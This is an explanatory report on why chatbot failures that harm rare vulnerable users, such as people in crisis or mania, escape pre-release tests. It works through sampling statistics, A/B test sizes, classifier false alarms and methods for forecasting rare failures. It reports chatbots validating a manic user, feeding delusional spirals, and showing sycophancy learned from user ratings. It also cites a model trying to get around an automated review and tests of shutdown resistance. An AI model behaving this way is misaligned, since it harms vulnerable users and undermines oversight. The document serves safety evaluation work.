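# Chatbot failures that show only in rare users and unusual conversations at mass scale

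## Who the rare users are and why tests before release miss them

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions from very large numbers of people, and a reply that is harmless to most of them can be dangerous to a few. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example. Someone excitedly tells the chatbot that after two nights without sleep they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The chatbot may take this for play and answer with friendly curiosity. Most people who type this are probably joking, or tired and showing off, and a playful answer does them no harm. But a person at the start of a manic episode (a period of abnormally high energy and confidence, often with little sleep) may read the same answer as agreement and drive.

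A failure like this can go undetected in every test developers run before release and then affect thousands of people. Tests miss it partly because of who those people are and partly because of how the tests work.

### Rare users and unusual conversations

A *rare user type* is a group that makes up a very small share of users and for whom the same reply can be much riskier than for others. The main groups here are people in crisis (including those thinking of suicide), minors, and people prone to mania or delusions (false beliefs that evidence does not shift). "Type" is slightly misleading because crisis and mania are states. Someone can be an ordinary user in March and highly vulnerable in April, so a developer can't simply identify these people when they sign up. Minors fit the definition less neatly because teenagers may not be a small share of users, though the teenagers for whom a particular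 reply is dangerous probably are.

A *tail interaction* is a type of exchange that makes up a very small share of traffic. Examples include conversations of thousands of messages, role-plays in which the chatbot keeps up a single character for months, and the use of a chatbot as one's only confidant. The last of these can become emotional reliance, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes as attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A long exchange can also become a *delusional spiral*, in which the user and chatbot build up a false belief together.

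Rare users are often the same people who have tail interactions. Someone who isn't sleeping has more hours to type, and someone with no one else to talk to has nobody to interrupt the conversation. Ignoring this overlap can make an estimate of how many people are at risk far too low. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in 1,000 is in a vulnerable state and one in 1,000 is in an extremely long conversation. If the two were independent, one user in a million would be in both situations. If a tenth of the vulnerable users had such conversations, the figure would be one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

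### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into a version of ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models.

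Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes replies to prompts, and each reply receives scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT can supply that last score. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets, and these weights shape the model's final behaviour.

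Training of this sort raises an average score, which can hide a severe failure on a rare prompt. Suppose a warmer, more agreeable style scores a tenth of a point higher on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and 100 points lower on the remaining one, which comes from a person in a manic episode. The total still rises by almost 900 points, so training favours the new style. A model can learn to treat rare prompts differently. OpenAI, for instance, trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent towards professional help. But the training has to include such prompts, and the reward signals have to score the responses properly. Otherwise, training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

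### What each check before release samples

Developers check a candidate model before releasing it. A description OpenAI published in May 2025 is a useful guide to these checks because it lists them individually, and each samples something different.

*Offline evaluations* run the model on a prepared set of prompts, without real users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They sample only situations that somebody thought to write down or collect. Safety evaluations work in a similar way, but a bad result can stop a launch. In May 2025, the ones that could do so dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Tests about malicious users are poorly suited to catching failures that affect a person who means no harm and is slowly losing touch with reality.

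In expert spot checks, experienced model designers talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. This can catch problems that no one wrote a test for. But it samples only the conversations that designers have at work, and a designer who plays a person in crisis knows they are pretending.

In *red teaming*, people inside or outside the company try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI did this for its most advanced models and for new product features that brought new risks, but not for every update. Red teamers find failures much more efficiently than chance would because they look for them on purpose, but their tests cover only what they think to try. A vulnerable user isn't trying to cause a failure and may reach one by a route that no attacker would have the patience to follow.

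An *A/B test* gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares them with the rest. It is the only one of these checks that samples real users in their daily lives, so it can include people in crisis. But it includes very few of them, and OpenAI judged its A/B tests by aggregate measures: thumbs up and down, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. A handful of very bad conversations barely changes these measures.

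In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, which include mania, to the standard safety tests for future models. The tests had long included measures for suicide and self-harm, but none for a case like the sleepless driver's.

### How many people the product reaches

Companies usually count their audience in *weekly active users*, people who used the product at least once in a given week. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023, according to figures from OpenAI's developer conference on 6 October 2025 that Willison (2025) recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. By the end of April 2025 the number was 500 million, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company claimed more than 800 million at the October conference and reported more than 900 million in March 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a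 figure of 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026.

These are all the company's own counts, but the growth would be large even if they were off by a wide margin. A group that stays at one user in 10,000 would have gone from 50,000 people in April 2025 to 120,000 in September 2026 through audience growth alone. Test sets do not grow with the audience unless someone enlarges them, and that solves only part of the problem.

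### Four reasons a failure can surface only after release

A failure may stay hidden because the tests include too few trials, because they leave out the people it harms, because the harm takes weeks to build up, or because users do not report the harm and may even rate it as good. A remedy for one of these causes may not fix the others. Most of the evidence on rare failures concerns one or two of them at a time.

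Tests before release may include too few conversations to reveal a rare failure. A chatbot generates its replies partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a dangerous answer only once in many thousands of attempts. If a failure occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such failures daily.

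Rare situations make this worse. OpenAI calls conversations that show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking extremely rare (by its estimates, each kind involves well under one per cent of users in a week), and warns that small differences in how it measures them can change its figures a good deal. It therefore builds offline tests from hard cases, chosen because they are likely to draw out a bad reply, instead of waiting for such conversations to occur. These tests are a sensible way to compare an old model with a new one, but they don't measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use, and OpenAI says their error rates do not represent average traffic. Selecting the cases also depends on someone having an idea of what a hard case looks like.

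Running more trials does not help if they all assume the same sort of user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such trials miss. They asked three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) everyday questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without a gym or whether to pay off debt before investing. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a profile of a specific fictional user, written for the study by health care or finance professionals.

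Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable person, the same answers scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For people with few vulnerabilities they scored 5 or 6, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, slightly too low for them. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that a judge who knows nothing about the user imagines an average one. Mentioning the user's circumstances in the question closed only part of the gap. When the researchers added up to five facts about the person, the score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile.

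There is some reason to doubt the size of the drop. No human experts checked the judge model's ratings, and its instructions allowed it to score highly vulnerable users a point lower than the scoring formula suggested, and users with strong resources a point higher. That rule may explain some of the two-point gap. The profiles also use a broad sense of vulnerability that includes low income, isolation and chronic illness, which are not rare. The direction of the result is still believable, because advice to eat less is fine for most people who ask how to lose weight but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

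Developers have designed both their products and their tests around the average user. OpenAI says it historically specified a single ideal behaviour for all users and, as ChatGPT grew, added further protections for those it knew were under 18. Who uses a chatbot, and for what, also changes after developers write the tests. In May 2025 OpenAI said people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much of a year earlier.

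A test that consists of one question and one answer can't show harm that develops over weeks or thousands of messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so a model that correctly points to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide may, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. Testers can look for this degradation without waiting weeks by giving the model a long conversation and checking its next reply.

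The user also changes, for example when a belief hardens or friends drop away. Testing a new model on stored conversations can't show this, because no one is there to react to its replies. OpenAI explained its faulty April 2025 update by saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, even if those came in a separate chat. The company now has a model write short notes on such signs, for use in later conversations if a serious safety concern arises. It also built tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. It reports a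 50 per cent improvement in safe responses in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many failures remain. These tests measure whether the model detects a warning sign, not whether months of use leave a person worse off.

**Harm that users like.** The sleepless driver would probably give the chatbot's friendly reply a thumbs-up. So might a person whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed, or a lonely person who has stopped calling friends because the chatbot is easier company. None of them is likely to complain. This feedback is worse than none because it marks harmful replies as good, and if the developer uses it as a reward signal, training will make such replies more common.

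In the A/B test for the April 2025 update, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A larger test with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Usage figures have the same weakness, because a person who comes to rely on a chatbot at the expense of everything else will use it more and is hard to tell from a satisfied customer.

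## The arithmetic of rare events among hundreds of millions of users

A few short formulas show how many trials a test needs to catch a rare failure. Each takes a failure rate and a number of trials. A trial can be a user, a conversation or a message, and confusing these units can easily lead to a wrong answer. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the users active in a given week, but only 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures are consistent because someone in a manic episode may still ask about recipes and train times. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs.

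### Expected counts and the chance of at least one failure

The expected number of failures is the number of trials, n, times the probability that any one of them fails, p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and so produces one harmful answer a day on average. The formula holds even when failures cluster, and if the probability varies between queries, p can be the average. The same calculation gives the number of users who would be expected to die in a given week even if they had never used a chatbot, a baseline that anyone reading health data needs for comparison.

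When harmful answers average one a day, some days will have none. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the million queries this comes to 63 per cent, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues treat this chance as roughly equal to the expected count, n × p, but that is true only when n × p is far below one.

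Once the expected number of failures reaches 3, the chance of at least one is 95 per cent, and at 10 a failure is practically certain. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even a one-in-a-million failure will occur at that volume, so it is useful to estimate how often. The expected number in a test is often below one, which makes it more useful to estimate the chance of seeing any failure at all.

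A model that answers a request safely once may still answer it harmfully if asked many times. Angell and colleagues tested five freely downloadable models with safety training on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people out of their banking details. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6 per cent rate with single answers but reached 64 per cent with 10,000, so the single answers did not reveal the difference between the two models.

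These requests came from an imagined wrongdoer, not a vulnerable user. The exact percentages also call for some caution because an automated judge marked the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests.

### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared two versions of a small model on a programming task that it could solve securely or insecurely. One version had extra training on secure code. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failure, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs for direct sampling to show that it had.

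A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the true failure rate, p. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this *rule of three* in 1983. By this rule, a thousand clean prompts rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 0.3 per cent. A model that failed on one prompt in 1,000 would pass such a test 37 per cent of the time.

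In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. The researchers applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The largest series was still compatible with 4 such injuries per 1,000 operations, and the smallest with 120 per 1,000.

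Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate has no failures in a safety test. The two smaller test sizes below are the sizes of existing public test sets.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
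| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these figures to defend safety benchmarks against people who think them close to worthless, and for common failures the defence works. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another fails half as often, a clean run of 520 prompts is almost 14 times as likely from the safer model, so it is strong evidence that the model tested is the safer one. But if the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, which is very weak evidence.

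Researchers and developers still report zeros for recent models. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an experiment that found no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. They also cite the safety document for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0 per cent of samples. For the 2,800 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one failure in 930. That may be good enough for a laboratory comparison, but a service that handled 100 million such tasks a day could fail more than 100,000 times daily without contradicting the result.

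The limit also assumes the testers would have recognised a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long, before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If graders spot only half of the bad replies, 1,000 prompts with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above 0.6 per cent.

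### A pilot with 10,000 users

A similar calculation can be made for users instead of prompts. If a developer gives a new model to 10,000 randomly chosen users for a week, and 0.07 per cent of them show signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI's estimate, which has problems of its own), the pilot includes about 7 such people. If each of them has a 10 per cent chance of receiving a harmful reply that week (a figure invented for this example), the expected number who receive one is 0.7, and the chance that none do is about 50 per cent.

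At the same rates, 800 million weekly users include 560,000 people in the group and 56,000 who receive a harmful reply each week. At the 1.2 billion users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, the numbers would be 840,000 and 84,000 if the group's share has stayed the same.

The pilot would need about 43,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these failures. Someone would also have to find that exchange among everything those users typed in a week, and then decide that it was more than a fluke.

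A pilot with no failures is even weaker evidence about the vulnerable group than about users in general, because only 7 of the 10,000 users belong to that group. For users in general, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for only 7 people, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 35 per cent. The developer could therefore see no failures in the pilot while a third of vulnerable users were at risk of a harmful reply each week. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 people from the group, and a random pilot would need roughly 430,000 users to include that many.

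### How an average hides a group

The overall failure rate is the average of the vulnerable group's rate and everyone else's, weighted by each group's share of users. Suppose that in a week, 1 per cent of the vulnerable group and 0.001 per cent of other users receive a harmful reply. If the vulnerable group makes up 0.07 per cent of users, the overall rate is 0.0007 × 1% + 0.9993 × 0.001%, or about 0.0017 per cent.

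If a new model raises the group's rate to 10 per cent and changes nothing for anyone else, the overall rate rises to 0.008 per cent. The share of users who get through the week without a harmful reply falls from 99.998 to 99.992 per cent. Among 800 million users, about 50,000 more people a week receive a harmful reply.

The average can even improve while vulnerable users fare much worse. Suppose the new model reduces the rate of harmful replies among other users from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, but makes vulnerable users ten times as likely to get one as before. The overall rate then falls from 0.101 to 0.097 per cent. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would count the new model as a safety improvement and release it.

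Averaging over messages instead of users makes rare failures even harder to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01 per cent of messages contain such signs, so these cases have a seventh of the weight in an average over messages.

When a risk differs between groups, drug safety researchers call this effect modification. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that a study that doesn't look for it will report an average effect and may miss particularly susceptible patients. They recommend reporting each group's results separately. That is easier in medicine, where a trial can record each patient's age and other illnesses, than for a chatbot developer.

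### How large an A/B test has to be

Suppose a harm reaches 1 user in 100,000 with the old version of a chatbot and 2 in 100,000 with the new one. How many users does an A/B test need to detect the doubling? Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number in each arm (the group of users that gets one version):

n = 2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

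Here p̄ is the average of the two rates and δ is their difference. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which is the chance of finding a difference when the versions are equally safe. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, the chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. With p̄ = 0.000015 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives about 2.4 million users per arm.

The test needs this many users because cases are so rare. Even with 2.4 million users in each arm, it should find only about 24 cases with the old version and 47 with the new one. Chance alone typically moves the gap between two such counts by about 8, so a gap of 23 stands out. With 100,000 users per arm, the developer would expect one case with the old version and two with the new one, which is too few to conclude anything.

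Smaller increases need far larger tests because the number of users required grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a rise of 50 per cent, from 1 to 1.5 per 100,000, takes about 8 million users per arm, while detecting a rise of 10 per cent takes about 165 million. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) advises experimenters who have no earlier results to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice. That standard is demanding for a severe harm, because even a 10 per cent rise affects 800 more people in a product with 800 million users.

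OpenAI could fairly easily find 4.7 million users for a test, since that is about 0.6 per cent of its 800 million. A company with 3 million users could not run the test. Even with enough users, OpenAI would still have to detect the harm.

An A/B test also has to count users rather than conversations, because it assigns people to versions and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. A hundred conversations from one user therefore contain much less information than one conversation from each of a hundred users. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe an experiment that would have run for one week under the standard formula but needed four weeks once they allowed for this resemblance.

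### Risk over a long conversation

If each reply in a conversation has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 per cent over 10 replies, almost 10 per cent over 100 and 63 per cent over 1,000. A test of short conversations would therefore greatly understate the risk to someone who has very long ones, even if the chatbot behaved no worse at the thousandth reply than at the first.

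But replies in a conversation are not independent, because the model writes each one in response to everything that came before, including its own earlier replies. If it has already agreed that the user is receiving secret messages, the next reply starts from that premise. The user also reacts to the replies, and may push harder after a refusal. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which tries to predict how many times a model must answer a prompt before it produces an unsafe output, also warns that a model's outputs are not always independent.

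Harmful replies may therefore come in runs. Imagine 1,000 conversations of 1,000 replies each, with 1,000 harmful replies among the million. If these were scattered at random, about 632 conversations would contain at least one. If the chatbot instead gave 100 harmful replies in a row each time it went wrong, all of them would fit into 10 conversations. The failure rate per reply is the same in both cases, but in the second, far fewer people are affected and each of them reads 100 harmful replies, which is closer to a delusional spiral.

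OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, so the risk of a harmful reply may also rise. If the risk is 0.1 per cent for each of the first 100 replies and 0.5 per cent for each later one, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 is 99 per cent. At a constant 0.1 per cent, it would be 63 per cent. A test that stopped after 100 replies could therefore measure the early risk accurately and still underestimate the risk over the whole conversation.

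### False alarms when real cases are rare

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so developers use classifiers to find the ones that show signs of crisis. A classifier's *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on both and also on how common real cases are:

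precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

If one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, a classifier with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity is right in only about 1 per cent of the conversations it flags. A million conversations contain 100 real cases, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which adds 9,999 false alarms, so only 99 of its 10,098 flags are right. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

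For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that it is this accurate would require testing it on 30,000 ordinary conversations with no false alarms.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of its authors, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the 13,000 babies screened before her had tested positive. If that meant the test never gave false alarms, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the false-alarm rate was at the upper limit given by the rule of three, 3 in 13,000, her chance of having it was 1.7 per cent. Smith and colleagues combined the screening record with a prior guess about how often such tests go wrong, and estimated her chance at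 5.3 per cent. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

Low precision also distorts the count of real cases. The classifier above flags about 1 per cent of conversations when the true figure is 0.01 per cent, so reporting the flagged share would overstate the true figure by a factor of about 100. Correcting for this requires a very good estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The distortion also depends on whether the unit is a message or a user. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 ordinary messages in a week has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag. People who send more messages would therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged as in crisis.

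False alarms also increase the number of users an A/B test needs. Suppose a developer tries to detect the doubling from 1 to 2 users per 100,000 with a classifier that catches every real case but also flags one unaffected user in 1,000. The developer must then distinguish 101 flagged users per 100,000 from 102, which requires about 160 million users per arm instead of 2.4 million.

A second check on the flagged conversations helps a lot. If another classifier is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about half of the conversations that both flag are real cases. But two classifiers may well make the same mistakes. For example, both could flag a convincing short story about a breakdown as a real case.

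### Where the formulas fail for rare users

Calculating the expected number of failures requires only the right average rate, but the chance of at least one failure, the rule of three and the basic A/B formula also require independent trials. Test sets often break this condition because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 294 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from 0.3 to roughly 1 per cent, although Kaur describes this use of the correction as an approximation. The same caution applies to red teaming, where an expert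 who asks 100 questions, each shaped by the previous answer, has run only one trial.

Reports can also be unclear about what they count. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, which reported bad responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were bad. A reader can work out the share of prompts that failed, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what a user would experience.

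The formulas also use a fixed rate, but the real rate can change over time, because the model, its users and their health can all be different a month after the pilot. Differences in risk between users are not a problem in themselves, because a random sample includes high-risk and low-risk users in their true proportions.

The assumption that fails most badly for rare users is that test participants come from the same population as the product's future users. Volunteers often differ from other people, as Hammad and colleagues warn about drug studies. If people in a manic episode are half as likely as others to join the 10,000-user pilot, the expected number of failures falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the chance of seeing none rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

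Written test prompts can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows only that the test prompts differ from ordinary use. They may better match deliberate attacks, but neither set was built to represent what a frightened person who hasn't slept might write.

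A clean test result sets no upper limit on failures in real use unless there is some reason to think that the test resembles real use. Kaur shows this by constructing a case in which nearly all the failures occur in situations that the test almost never samples. Methods that extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment have the same limitation, and Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the queries in both come from the same distribution. A test that includes nobody from the vulnerable group has no chance of revealing a failure that affects only that group.

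## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

When a test of 1,000 prompts produces no bad replies, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it treats all the prompts alike. Some may have come close to producing a bad reply, while others never would have. Two recent methods measure how close each prompt came and use the results to estimate failures too rare to show up in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a harmful reply to a single prompt with far fewer samples than direct counting needs.

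### Measuring how close a prompt came to failing

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. If a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 500 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.2 per cent. A test that samples one reply per prompt will almost always record that prompt as safe, just as it would a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a billion.

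Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of the problem. They took tiny language models that always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) and estimated how often random text would make a model output a particular token. The tokens they picked came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the results against roughly 4.3 billion runs.

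The most accurate methods searched for inputs likely to trigger the token and then corrected for having searched. Another approach fitted a curve to the model's internal activity and extended it to rarer cases. It was less accurate but still better than direct sampling, and it doesn't require anyone to find an example of the failure. That can matter a lot because, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the search often finds nothing for the rarest tokens and then returns an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

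These experiments differ greatly from real chatbot use. The inputs were strings of randomly drawn tokens, and Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

Jones and colleagues moved to realistic prompts and longer outputs. For a set of n prompts, which they call queries, they forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability of any prompt in the set. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50 per cent. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each prompt once:

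aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is the natural measure for a failure that must never happen even once. It is less useful for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, where almost any failure has an aggregate risk close to 100 per cent. Behaviour frequency is more informative there because it indicates roughly how many people write something that the chatbot regularly answers badly.

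### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent measurements tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits their data. They argue for this by analogy with how language models improve during training, but don't prove it.

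The method starts with the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, which it converts into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extending it never produces a probability above 100 per cent. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the highest scores lie on a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the share they are interested in (1 in 100,000 for a deployment of 100,000 prompts) and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

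In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The highest score is −1.5, or an elicitation probability of 1.1 per cent. The tenth highest, which one prompt in 100 reaches, is −2.0, or 0.06 per cent. If the ten highest scores lie on a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.5 to the highest score.

| Number of prompts | Highest score expected | Elicitation probability | Source |
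|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 37% | forecast |

With one reply per prompt, this test would almost always produce no bad replies. But the forecast implies that a million prompts probably include one that gets a bad reply more than a third of the time.

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. An elicitation probability of 50 per cent corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about 5.4 million prompts. A service that received 100 million prompts a day would therefore get about 18 prompts a day that produce a bad reply more than half the time.

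This second forecast is much more sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase added 0.4 to the score instead of 0.5, the service would get about 2 such prompts a day, and if it added 0.6, about 77. The same changes would move the worst-query risk among a million prompts only to 26 or 48 per cent. Since the slope depends on ten prompts, a different random sample of 1,000 could easily change it this much.

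### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method in early 2025 on models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

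In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value, meaning at most ten times too high or too low. The average error over all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been far off on average. Jones and colleagues separately report that 86 per cent of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude.

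For comparison, they also tested what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Ordinary prompts largely determine the shape of that curve. This method did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and was too optimistic in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel-tail method. For behaviour frequency, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 6, and the log-normal ones by a factor of several thousand.

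An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method is biased towards overestimating the risk. Parulekar and Liu argue that overestimating can be the better error. When they penalised underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate beat a less biased one. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people should probably prefer an overestimate too, though one 50 times too high could lead people to ignore the next warning.

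In most of these forecasts, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies, but the measure had the weakness that the same information in a different word order didn't count. They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked each reply for a telltale keyword. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50 per cent but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

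In another experiment, the researchers generated about 100,000 sets of instructions, none malicious, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. This shows that the approach can be used beyond deliberate attacks, but choosing between two options is much simpler than answering someone in distress.

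### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

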